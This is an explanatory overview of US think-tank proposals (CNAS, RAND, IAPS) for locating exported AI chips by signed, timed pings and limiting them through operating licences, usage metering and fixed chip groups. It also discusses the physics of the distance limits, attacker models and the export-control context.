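# Think-Tank Proposals for Locating AI Chips by Timed Ping, 2024–2025

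## Why chips are hard to track and how a timed ping limits where one can be

Delay-based location verification is a proposed way to check where an exported AI chip is. A trusted computer at a known location sends the chip a short message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the round-trip time sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. The result is imprecise, but it can be enough to show, for example, that a chip is too close to Kuala Lumpur to be in China. Several US policy institutes argued in 2024 and 2025 that even this rough estimate would help officials enforce export controls.

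### What the export rules leave out of sight

In these proposals, an AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running AI models, usually a graphics processor (GPU) built for data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted exports of the most powerful ones since October 2022. Exporters need a licence to send them to China or the other countries under a US arms embargo, which BIS lists as Country Group D:5 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS reviews most applications with a presumption of denial.

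"Barred" was a fair word in 2024, when the first proposals appeared, but it is slightly loose now. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips bound for China to case-by-case review, on certain conditions. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November, now also requires exporters to get a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies that have a US parent. BIS chose those five because it sees a higher than normal risk that chips exported there will be diverted, meaning moved to a country or user that the rules forbid.

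Chips keep moving after the first sale. Some buyers get them directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others through a few big distributors that supply small resellers worldwide. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes who is legally responsible for a chip along this chain. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they knew it intended to divert the chips, although they may not ignore warning signs. The foreign reseller is liable under US law, but to prove a case against it, investigators may need company records and site visits abroad, and therefore another government's help.

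CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who used a shell company in Malaysia to buy 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to show inspectors, and then shipped them to China. According to CNAS, neither exporters nor the Commerce Department had a reliable way to know who held a chip after export. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites estimates ranging from tens of thousands to a million chips smuggled into China in 2024.

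BIS can inspect chips on site, which Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly effective, but inspections require more staff and money than BIS has. They think the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for the agency for fiscal year 2027 would still not be enough. An automated check that could run on every chip as often as desired would at least help BIS decide where to send its inspectors.

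Four institutes account for most of the proposals. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) works on defence and foreign policy. RAND is a much larger research organisation with long ties to the US government. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the Institute for Progress (IFP) are smaller and younger. Authorship of the papers overlaps considerably. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote CNAS's January 2024 report on governing chips through built-in functions. Aarne and a co-author named Brass then wrote IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which contains the fullest early account of the timing method. Fist wrote CNAS's December 2024 paper with Vivek Chilukuri and IFP fellow Tao Burga. Erich Grunewald of IAPS has studied chip smuggling since 2023 and has also published with Aarne.

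An implementation plan informed by interviews with seven professors has the same title as the IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, and openly builds on Brass and Aarne's work. Agreement among such closely related documents should count for less than agreement among independent ones. The idea has still reached Congress, where the Chip Security Act lists pings among the permissible checks. The bill was still pending in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

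### Why not GPS

IAPS considered satellite positioning for AI chips and rejected it. A chip with a GPS receiver could in principle find its position to within a few metres, as a phone does, and report it. But civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and even an unsophisticated forger can imitate them. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin once used false signals to steer a yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong. Satellite signals are also weak indoors, and AI chips operate inside data centres, among metal racks and radio interference. Some receivers resist forgery, but they typically need extra antennas or sensors, for which an AI chip has little room, and the encrypted frequencies are for military use.

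IP addresses, wifi networks and phone masts did no better in the IAPS survey, because they depend on public infrastructure with a long record of manipulation. The interview-based plan, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, still keeps a small role for satellites. Galileo, the European counterpart of GPS, offers authenticated signals, which could supplement the timing method at data centres near a forbidden border if the owners agreed to install antennas.

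### One check, step by step

With GPS, the chip makes the measurement and the regulator has to believe it. A timed ping puts the clock at the regulator's end, in a landmark server: a trusted machine at a known place. (A ping is any short message that a computer sends over a network in order to time the reply.) *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the exchange in outline, and it goes roughly like this:

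1. The chip and the landmark server open an encrypted connection over the internet.
2. The server generates a fresh random number, called the challenge, sends it to the chip and starts its clock.
3. The chip uses a secret key, stored inside it and unique to it, to compute a digital signature on the challenge, and sends the signature back.
4. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives. The reading is the round-trip time, in milliseconds.
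5. The server verifies the signature with the public key that belongs to that chip. If the signature is good, the reading counts.

Each challenge must be new and unpredictable. Otherwise a reply could be prepared before the challenge was sent, and the time it took to arrive would not limit how far away the chip could be.

The check needs both timing and a signature to prove that a particular chip is within a given distance. Timing alone would prove only that something nearby answered, and any computer can answer a ping. The signature proves that the right chip answered, but without timing that chip could be anywhere on Earth. Scott Best, an engineer at the chip-security firm Rambus, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that the hard part of using pings is knowing whether they are genuine, and that authenticated connections solve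 this problem.

Security engineers call the wider technique remote attestation. A device gives a distant party cryptographic proof of its identity and the state of its software, and reveals no more than it has to. Google already does this to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. IAPS treats location verification as a special case of remote attestation with a timing measurement added, and compares it to the way mobile networks check phones' serial numbers to block stolen handsets. The comparison is loose, because a phone merely reports its serial number and does not prove it with a signature that only the holder of a key can produce.

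*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which deals with much more ambitious security hardware, notes that for a location check a device needs only a reliable way to prove its identity. The proposals could therefore treat location as an early and cheap application. The check also depends on the key staying inside the chip, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that it may not.

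### From milliseconds to kilometres

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. Best told Semiconductor Engineering that, at fibre speed, a ping takes about 20 ms to cross the United States from coast to coast.

IAPS states the limit for a one-way trip: the greatest possible distance in kilometres is 200 times the travel time in milliseconds. A landmark server times the journey there and back, which halves the figure:

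maximum distance (km) = 200 × round-trip time (ms) ÷ 2 = 100 × round-trip time (ms)

A signed reply after 10 ms therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The two legs may take different times, but neither can be shorter than the straight line between server and chip, so the round trip takes at least twice the straight-line time. Any time the chip spends computing its signature makes the limit looser but still true. If signing took 2 ms of the 10, the chip was really within 800 km, which is also within 1,000 km.

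The formula's weakness is that its figure of 200 assumes the message travelled through ordinary fibre, and radio signals move faster than light does in glass. A cautious regulator can instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, which nothing can exceed. The multiplier is then 150 instead of 100, and the same 10 ms reply puts the chip within 1,500 km. After informal experiments with real ping times, IAPS roughly guessed that chips fairly close to a server would often answer too slowly to satisfy this stricter rule, perhaps more than half the time.

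A slow reply does not show that a chip is far away, because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest path and congestion adds further delay. IAPS gives the example of a packet from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km to cover a distance of about 7,500 km. In the same paper, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai is about 356 ms, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, which is some nine times as far away. By the formula, a reply that takes 356 ms places the chip within 35,600 km. Since no two places on the Earth's surface are more than about 20,000 km apart, any reply that takes 200 ms or longer does not rule out any location on Earth.

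Delay can only loosen the limit on a chip's distance, so a server can ping the same chip many times and keep the fastest signed reply, as the interview-based plan recommends. Slowing the replies on purpose does not help an owner prove that the chip is in a permitted place. As AI Frontiers points out, regulators have reason to look more closely at a chip that could apparently be anywhere in the world. A bad network connection produces the same reading, however, so slow replies alone don't show that the owner is hiding the chip.

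### Ruling a country out and estimating a position

The formula supports two different kinds of check, and the proposals do not all mean the same one when they write of verifying location.

An exclusion test uses one landmark server to check only whether a chip is too close to that server to be in a forbidden country. If the server is 1,200 km from the nearest point of that country, a signed reply within 12 ms clears the chip when the limit is based on the fibre speed. At the vacuum speed, the reply must arrive within 8 ms, so the 10 ms reply above would pass under the first rule and fail under the second. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald gave the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia and said officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" from the delay. CNAS's December 2024 paper likewise proposes confirming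 that a chip is not in China.

A pass holds only for the moment of the reply, and chips in a crate or a warehouse do not answer pings, a gap that Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge. A pass also does not show which permitted country the chip is in. This matters more under the rule of November 2026 than it did in 2024, because moving a chip from Malaysia to Thailand without a required licence now breaks the rules too, and a test designed to exclude China would not detect the move. Ruling out a close neighbour requires a much faster reply. Kuala Lumpur and Singapore are about 300 km apart, so a server in one can rule out the other only if the reply comes back within 3 ms.

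A position estimate, the more ambitious check, uses delays to several landmark servers to calculate the area where the chip probably is. Each delay sets the radius of a circle around its server, and the chip should lie where the circles overlap. If the circles were based on the speed of light alone, the overlap would be as trustworthy as an exclusion test but usually too large to be of much use. Methods that give tighter estimates also use measurements of how long messages normally take to travel known distances in a given region. These estimates are only as good as the assumption that the chip's traffic behaves like the measured traffic, and uneven delays, deliberate or accidental, can put the estimated area in the wrong place.

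From the start, IAPS distinguished the exclusion test, which it called the "anti-smuggling geolocation problem", from estimating a chip's position, which it called the "general geolocation problem". It thought the exclusion test was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, but said the general problem still had several unresolved issues. Solving the general problem would still be very useful. With a good position estimate and a chip registry (a database of chips, their owners and their declared locations), an agency could check whether each chip is where its owner says it is, and could detect a move between two permitted countries as well as a move to China.

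## CNAS, January 2024: location checks within a chip licensing system

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a system that could stop a chip from running as well as give officials information about it, which is all a timed ping does. The chip would work only while its owner kept renewing a digital permit, which could depend on the chip's export terms. Besides enforcing export rules, Aarne, Fist and Withers also wanted AI developers to be able to prove how much computation a training run had used, and thought such proofs could one day support international agreements.

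### How the licence works

CNAS calls the permit an operating licence, a small digital file that the chip reads and that expires. It is different from an export licence, which is the government's permission to ship the chip abroad. CNAS likens the operating licence to the product keys that unlock paid software. A closer precedent is Intel On Demand, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* mentions. Customers use it to buy licences that unlock certain functions of Intel's chips.

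The proposed architecture has four parts:

1. A security module, which is a hardened circuit on every high-performance data-centre AI chip, can block the rest of the chip from operating.
2. The module checks that the chip's firmware (the low-level software that runs on it) is genuine and up to date. When the maker fixes a security flaw, owners have to install the fix to keep using the chip.
3. The chip can use remote attestation to prove its state, for example which firmware it has loaded. Ideally it does this in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the chip that keeps the owner from altering the evidence and the verifier from seeing the owner's data.
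4. Where the rules call for one, the module also checks for a current operating licence for that particular chip. Without it, the chip stops.

The last two parts depend on the second, because an owner who could install altered firmware might make the chip attest to anything or skip the licence check.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes a licence file format with three safeguards. The issuer signs each licence, and the chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, so owners cannot forge one. Each licence includes the chip's identity number, which makes a copy useless on another chip. Licences carry rising serial numbers, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it used. In this version, a licence runs out after a set amount of computation, and a chip without one may slow down rather than stop. Both ideas also appear in RAND's work on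 usage limits.

CNAS left open whether the manufacturer or a regulator would issue the licences. In the Wired article *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, Knight (2024) reported that the issuer could be a government or an international body. Fist told him that the same mechanism could prevent a developer from deploying a model until it had passed a safety evaluation. That is a much broader power than catching smugglers, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* warns that a regulator with too much control over chips could misuse it.

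### When a chip fails the location check

CNAS's location check relies on the speed of light, as the exclusion test does. In rough outline, a landmark server would ping the chip before its licence ran out. If the signed reply came back fast enough to rule out the chip being in a forbidden country, the issuer would sign a new licence. Otherwise the old one would expire and the security module would shut the chip down.

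CNAS gives two examples of when an operating licence would be useful: when the owner turns out to have acquired the chip in breach of export controls, and when the user refuses a legally required check. A failed location check could be evidence of the breach, and a chip that never responds to one might count as a refusal.

IAPS calls this kind of control "region locking" and refers readers to CNAS for how it might work on a chip. It compares the control to printer cartridges, which often work only in printers sold in the same region. IAPS also suggests a milder penalty, slowing the chip's data exchange with other chips until the owner explains the result. That would hurt large training runs most, because they depend on fast connections between many chips. The Chip Security Act does not go even this far, since its text, as quoted by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, does not require a kill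 switch or geofencing.

The main advantage of a licence over a ping alone is that an unresponsive chip stops working when its licence expires. With pings alone, the 2,400 chips smuggled from Malaysia to China would have stopped responding in transit, and officials would have had to decide what that meant. If the chips had also needed operating licences, they would have worked in China only until the licences expired, provided that no one bypassed the security module. Shorter licences would reduce what a smuggler gains, but honest owners would have to renew more often.

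Honest owners also suffer when a connection is bad. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden location whenever the measurements fail to rule it out. This is sensible if the consequence is a phone call or an inspection, but much harder to defend if a data centre stops working because of a poor internet connection. The paper lists false alarms as an open research problem. It also raises the question of how location checks could work in data centres that keep their chips off the internet for security. A ping needs a live connection, whereas an owner could carry a licence file into the building.

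### How near the server has to be

Whether an honest owner passes the location check depends largely on the chip's distance from the nearest landmark server. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went through the calculations for CNAS's proposal and concluded that trusted servers would have to be near the chips.

Suppose a server is 900 km from the nearest forbidden border. By the stricter, vacuum-speed rule, a signed reply within 6 ms proves that the chip is on the permitted side. But the reply has to cross a real network, for which the post assumes a delay of 0.03 ms per kilometre. At that rate a message covers 200 km in 6 ms, or 100 km each way, so a chip more than 100 km from the server will fail even if it is on the permitted side. This assumption is pessimistic. A perfectly straight fibre has a delay of only 0.005 ms per kilometre, which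 would let a chip up to 600 km away pass.

So on the post's assumption, the server's distance from the chip can be at most a ninth of its distance from the border, or two-thirds over ideal fibre. These ratios hold only if the distance to the border is measured from the server. The post's general formula uses the distance from the chip, which makes little difference when the chip and server are close together. But if the server is 600 km closer to the border than the chip's declared site is, a chip as much as 600 km inside the forbidden country could meet the 6 ms limit.

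The post then takes South Korea as an example and does measure from the server, which it puts in Seoul. Its figures, which are correct, give the latest moment at which a reply could still rule out each neighbour:

| Neighbour | Straight-line distance from Seoul | Limit at vacuum speed | Limit at fibre speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 38 km | 0.25 ms | 0.38 ms |
| China, across the Yellow Sea | 390 km | 2.6 ms | 3.9 ms |
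| Japan | 500 km | 3.3 ms | 5 ms |

Japan is in the table only to illustrate distance, but the other two rows are a real problem. Microsoft reported a median round trip of 10 ms between its Azure cloud's two South Korean regions in the month to 19 June 2024. At either signal speed, the circle around Seoul for a 10 ms reply reaches well into North Korea and China, so a server in Seoul typically could not clear a chip elsewhere in South Korea. To rule out North Korea under the stricter rule, the server would have to be within about 25 km of the chip, even with ideal fibre between them.

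These are median times, and a regulator can ping repeatedly and keep the fastest reply, so the post probably overstates the obstacle posed by congestion. Repeated pings do not help with indirect cable routes. Another exercise in the post, based on ping times measured in British Columbia, mistakenly multiplies the signal speed by the full round-trip time instead of half of it, which doubles every distance and exaggerates the problem.

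To reduce false alarms, the post proposes sending an ordinary unsigned ping to the chip's reported address as well as the signed challenge. The server takes the signed challenge's response time and subtracts the unsigned ping's time and the known time the chip needs to produce a signature. Ordinary congestion should largely cancel out, and any remaining delay suggests that the chip is not at its reported address. This might be useful for noticing changes, but the post acknowledges that someone could falsify the unsigned baseline. That makes it weaker evidence than the original test, which relies on the fact that no owner can make a signal travel faster than light.

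In a May 2025 talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, proposed putting a trusted module at a known place very close to the chips. The module would ping nearby GPUs and expect a signed reply in under 10 microseconds, which puts a chip within 1.5 km even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. Foster, like CNAS, would combine the location check with time-limited licences. Distance to a border would hardly matter, but regulators would need a trusted module at every site, some assurance that nobody had moved it, and chips that sign very quickly. Signing takes less than 1 ms, according to a guess in the LessWrong post. That is fast enough for a server in the same region, but 1 ms is a hundred times Foster's limit.

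### Three kinds of attacker

Well-placed servers are of little use if the owner can take control of the chip. CNAS acknowledges that manufacturers do not typically design commercial security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. How much protection a chip needs depends on who is likely to attack it, and CNAS distinguishes three contexts. An "adversary" here is anyone who tries to bypass the mechanism, including an otherwise ordinary company.

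In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery, as an international company that depends on its good standing with regulators would be. The security features already on the chip may be enough here, with a licence added through a firmware update. CNAS also thought such an early licence could be an extra precaution on exports already planned for places with a high risk of diversion.

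Attackers in a covertly adversarial context will spend substantial sums but want to avoid getting caught. Tamper-evident hardware, the next step in CNAS's plan, is best suited to deterring them. Any attempt to interfere with it leaves a permanent trace, but this deters attackers only if someone might look for the trace, so CNAS recommends this level of protection where occasional physical inspections are possible.

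In an openly adversarial context, attackers will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out. Leaving evidence of tampering does not deter them, so the hardware has to withstand the attack, which CNAS calls tamper-proofing. CNAS says the mechanisms would need substantial testing before they are used in more adversarial settings, such as exports of controlled chips to China.

A front company in Malaysia has reason to fear an inspection, but once it smuggles its chips into China, their new owner has much less to fear from one. Tamper-evident hardware might therefore discourage tampering before the chips leave Malaysia but do little afterwards, when the operating licence is supposed to take effect. To work on smuggled chips, the licence needs close to the strongest protection against tampering.

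In 2024, nobody had shown that such protection was available for AI chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), which cites CNAS on this point, found only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice, and described making it affordable, scalable and compatible with the most advanced AI chips as an unsolved challenge. Relying on a single security module is also a risk because an attacker who defeats it defeats every check that depends on it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each checking authorisation separately. This would be harder to attack but would require new generations of chips, whereas CNAS hoped to begin with firmware.

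### What chips already had, and how long the rest would take

CNAS bases its case for feasibility on products already in use. It says that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple have many of the necessary features. The iPhone's hardware keeps unauthorised apps from being installed, and many multiplayer games use a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module to prevent cheating. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* also notes that Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, has dedicated circuits for encrypting data passing between it and the rest of the computer.

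These examples show that chip makers know how to build the parts. They are weaker evidence that the parts would withstand a smuggler's attacks, because unlocking thousands of data-centre GPUs is worth much more than breaking the protection on a phone or a game. AI chips at the time had only some components of the full architecture. CNAS thought that makers could close most of the gaps with moderate effort by extending existing functions, and that protecting against tampering would be the hard part. Security engineers have since questioned whether the existing features can even prove a chip's identity.

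CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of serious technical work. If they had started when the paper was published, they would have finished between July 2025 and January 2028. Every chip sold in the meantime would lack the new protection, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* points out that such chips are harder to govern and growing quickly in number. CNAS also wanted a way to track who owns data-centre chips, and inspections where necessary, so BIS would still have had both tasks.

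To start the work, CNAS asked the White House to set up a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency for technical standards. It also recommended a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of existing chips. The firms would do most of the research at their own expense, in return for what CNAS calls "advance export market commitments". Under these, the Commerce Department would promise access to certain markets to firms that built in an agreed set of security features. It could, for example, promise not to extend export controls to new countries, or to ease the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China.

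Such a promise is valuable only if companies expect it to outlast development, which takes years. BIS has since eased its rules for some chips and tightened them for some countries. A chip maker that began the work in 2024 would have had to plan around both changes.

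## RAND, 2024: usage limits built into chips and a workshop on feasibility

In January 2024, the same month CNAS's proposals appeared, RAND published the working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales, Everett Smith and four colleagues. It proposes two ways to limit what an AI chip can do, wherever the chip is. Under offline licensing, which is close to CNAS's operating licence, a chip stops or slows down unless its owner keeps supplying new permits. A fixed set, which Kulp and his colleagues introduced, is a group of chips that can exchange data at high speed only with one another. Neither mechanism uses a timed ping or shows officials where a chip is.

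The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "technical solutions to exempt items" under entries 3A090 and 4A090 of the US export control list, which cover advanced chips and the computers built around them. BIS (2023) had simplified 3A090 three months earlier. RAND was therefore looking for built-in features that might justify exempting a chip from the controls. According to the abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper covers the export-control aims that such features could support, how attackers might compromise them and how designers could protect them. Petrie (2024) reports in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* that BIS had asked for technical proposals of this kind.

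Kulp later helped write *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which is more cautious about exemptions. According to the paper, governments might need extremely high confidence in the hardware before they rolled back any controls, and it is more feasible that good hardware would make them less likely to extend controls to more countries. If smugglers were sending chips to China through third countries, for example, the US might want to extend controls to those countries, but reliable location checks could let companies keep selling there.

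### A licence that runs out with use

In RAND's licensing system, a signed file called a licence allows a chip a certain amount of work. A meter counts the work, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The system is "offline" in that the chip needs no live connection to whoever issues the licences.

Much depends on what the meter counts. Kulp and his colleagues listed several candidates, each of which tracks a somewhat different use of the chip:

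| What the meter counts | What the count mainly tracks |
|---|---|
| Floating-point arithmetic | High-accuracy matrix multiplication, the basic operation of AI models |
| Integer arithmetic | Faster, less exact matrix multiplication |
| Data moved to and from memory | Model weights, intermediate results and batches of training data |
| Data moved between AI chips | Training or running one model on many chips |
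| Data moved to the rest of the computer | Saving a model during training, loading data |
| Energy or clock cycles | How heavily the owner is using the hardware |

A regulator who wanted to restrict only large training runs could meter and limit the traffic between chips without limiting the computation on each chip. To disable smuggled chips altogether, the regulator could instead meter and limit clock cycles, the regular pulses that time a chip's operations.

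*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) credits RAND with observing that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use, data traffic and power, and that designers could add logic to cap these at a licensed maximum. Engineers normally use such counters to find out why a program is slow, so they have no reason to falsify them, but a chip's owner would have a reason if the readings were used to stop the chip. RAND suggested taking several readings and checking them against each other. The 2026 paper still rates on-chip metering as needing research and development.

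Petrie worked out the simplest version he could, in the hope that chip makers could deliver it quickly as a firmware update. It runs as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware and that the firmware is no older than a set minimum version.
2. It looks in its memory for a valid, unused licence, checking the signature, the chip's identity number and the serial number.
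3. If it finds one, it permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works.
5. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it has none, it refuses to compute until the owner supplies one.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second, a typical speed for a data-centre GPU, would use these up in just under seven days. He chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because he only wanted to switch chips on or off. The owner of a data centre with no internet connection could email a list of chip numbers to the regulator and get the licence files back.

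The third step is difficult because the chip has to record used licences in memory that its owner cannot rewrite. Petrie suggests using the one-time fuses that many chips already use to record their minimum firmware version, but guesses that only tens or hundreds of bits may be free. If each one-week licence used up one bit, 100 spare bits would last less than two years. Longer licences would solve this, but would also let a smuggled chip run for longer before it stopped.

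His alternative needs no such record. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a new random number and waits for the regulator to sign it. This reverses the roles in the ping's challenge, and the exchange isn't timed, so it proves nothing about distance. The owner also has to contact the regulator after every restart.

Usage limits would also burden honest owners, because in Petrie's basic design, as in RAND's discussion of the problem, a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current allowance. A power cut on the second day of a week-long licence would waste the remaining five days. A data centre with thousands of chips could keep spare licences, but a cautious regulator would want proof that the owner had used the old ones before issuing more.

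### How soon licensing could work

Petrie thought a firmware proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six months, with deployment possible within a year. More secure hardware would follow in two to four years, a figure he took from CNAS. These are his estimates, not RAND's, and he called the development times rough because chip makers do not publish the details of their designs.

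Petrie's optimism rests mainly on Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which states that the chip verifies its firmware and refuses outdated versions. He infers that the chip must have some secure memory. The inference is reasonable but a weak basis for a one-year schedule, and he acknowledges that he does not know how much of the memory is free. He also compares the job with the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some of its GPUs in 2021. Those limits had to detect mining and slow only that, whereas a chip without a licence can simply refuse all work.

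Petrie concedes that, without new hardware, the design remains open to physical attack. Like RAND, he worries most about attacks that someone could repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. An attack that takes delicate work and expensive equipment for every chip threatens export controls less, because a large training run needs so many chips.

For chips already sold, owners would have to install firmware that can shut down their hardware. Petrie would have governments require the update where they can, and elsewhere make it a condition of keeping a warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. These incentives might persuade a legitimate cloud company, but they are unlikely to persuade someone who holds smuggled chips and would not get approval anyway. In practice, licensing would therefore mostly cover chips that had the firmware before they were diverted.

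CNAS had left open who should issue the licences. Petrie argues that chip makers should not, since a company that refuses its own customers gets bad publicity and may be slow to refuse. He would let chip makers distribute licences that a regulator has approved. The system could also require several regulators to sign each licence, which would protect it if one of them lost control of its signing key.

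### Chips that connect only to their own group

A fixed set needs no permits. It relies on the fact that developers train the largest models on many thousands of chips at once, and that those chips must constantly exchange data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes the arrangement roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer assembles a number of chips into a unit called a pod and authorises each chip to connect only to the others in it.
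2. A root of trust, a protected component on which the other security checks depend, confirms that the connections are the original ones.
3. Data moves at full speed inside the pod, but the link to anything outside is deliberately slow.
4. If the chips detect an added chip or altered firmware, they stop working.

A slow link between pods would greatly slow the training of a large model split across them. Suppose, hypothetically, that two pods are training a model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. After each round, they have to combine their corrections to every parameter, which come to 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. This takes half a second at 400 gigabytes per second but more than three minutes at one gigabyte per second, and a training run has many thousands of rounds. The limit would barely affect someone who only wants answers from a finished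 model that fits inside one pod, since text takes up very little data.

This makes the fixed set an appealing compromise for exports. A university or hospital abroad could buy a pod and use it freely, but a buyer who collected fifty pods would not get a machine fifty times as powerful for training. Chip makers might also want a similar limit, because some customers have breached Nvidia's terms by wiring together large numbers of its cheaper gaming GPUs to train AI models.

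The practical difficulties are considerable, though. Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and a pod that accepts only its original members cannot easily accept a replacement. The right pod size is also uncertain and will change as chips get faster and training methods improve. Researchers are already developing ways to train models across distant sites with much less communication. If these work well enough, the slow link will be much less of a restriction than it is now. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* predicts that this will weaken limits on clusters far more than licences or location checks, which do not depend on how chips communicate with each other.

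The same paper offers an adjustable cap as an alternative. Every chip would have a cryptographic identity and a limit on how many other chips it could exchange data with, which a regulator could raise or lower later. Chips would have to authenticate each other before exchanging data, and probably encrypt everything they sent. The H100's encryption circuits do not cover the fast links between GPUs, which would probably need their own. Replacing a broken chip should be easier under this scheme, but the channel the regulator uses to change the cap would give attackers a new target.

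### Limits on use and checks on location

The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* classes location checks as "effective oversight", and fixed sets and offline licensing as "rule enforcement". The case of the smuggler in Malaysia who bought 2,400 chips and sent them to China illustrates how the two would differ in practice.

Pings would at least have shown that the chips had stopped responding, while fixed sets might not have alerted anyone. But if the manufacturer had sold the chips as ten pods of 240, the buyers in China would have had ten separate machines and could not easily have used all 2,400 chips for one training run. The limit would have applied without any action by BIS, which would have been some help to an agency with too few inspectors. It would not have kept the chips out of China or reduced what each pod could do alone.

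Offline licences could have stopped all 2,400 chips, but only if the regulator had learned that something was wrong. The regulator could require applicants to state a chip's location, as Petrie suggests, but a smuggler could give a false one. Petrie relies on random inspections to discover missing chips, whose licences the regulator would then refuse to renew. But an inspector who came before the Malaysian smuggler shipped the chips out would have found them in place, and the regulator would have kept renewing the licences until somebody checked again.

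A ping could fill that gap, and the Playbook suggests using offline licensing to enforce location-based restrictions. But pings are closer to ready than usage limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates software-based delay checks, but not metering, as feasible in the near term. A government mainly worried about smuggling therefore has good reason to start with pings and add limits later. RAND's designs are more useful to a government that wants to sell chips to buyers it does not fully trust, because such a buyer may keep all the chips where it promised and still use them for a forbidden training run.

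### The August 2024 workshop

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* grew out of an August 2024 workshop that was separate from RAND's own work. Researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy considered there whether mechanisms like RAND's were technically feasible, how attackers might defeat them and what research the mechanisms still needed. Kulp, one of the paper's three lead authors, was a RAND fellow at the time of writing, but according to a note, the views are not RAND's.

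The resulting paper treats both of RAND's ideas as promising but unfinished, and describes research on licensing for AI chips as "nascent". Open questions include whether the technology that checks firmware on today's chips is strong enough to protect a licence, and how an issuer could manage licences for hundreds of thousands of chips. The paper treats location verification as a separate mechanism and refers readers to IAPS's work on it, not RAND's. For location verification, the open questions include how accurate the estimates can be near countries under export controls, and whether the system could handle millions of chips.

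The paper prefers mechanisms that owners can add to existing chips, because a new chip design could take several years to reach production. This favours Petrie's firmware licence over any fixed set that needs new circuits. The paper also recommends flexible tools, because nobody can predict which rules governments will want in a few years. A limit that a regulator can change remotely is more flexible than one fixed at the factory, but it is harder to secure. The paper does not settle whether anyone can build such a limit without making it easy for "moderately resourced actors" to bypass.

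## IAPS, April 2024: a software-only design with a few dozen landmark servers

RAND's usage limits don't require knowing where a chip is, but CNAS's operating licences can't catch a smuggler without a location check. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, written for IAPS by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, proposed adding this check to AI chips through software alone and placing a few dozen landmark servers around the world, at an estimated cost of under $1 million. Brass and Aarne did not expect it to stop every smuggler.

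### Finding any chip, or ruling out one country

Brass and Aarne use the term "general geolocation problem" for finding a chip anywhere in the world without knowing beforehand where it might be. A regulator who could solve this problem could trace a stolen chip or notice a large cluster of chips running in one place, as well as check chips against a registry. IAPS was interested in clusters because an October 2023 US executive order, since revoked, had introduced reporting requirements for those capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. But detecting a cluster would require location estimates accurate to within a few kilometres.

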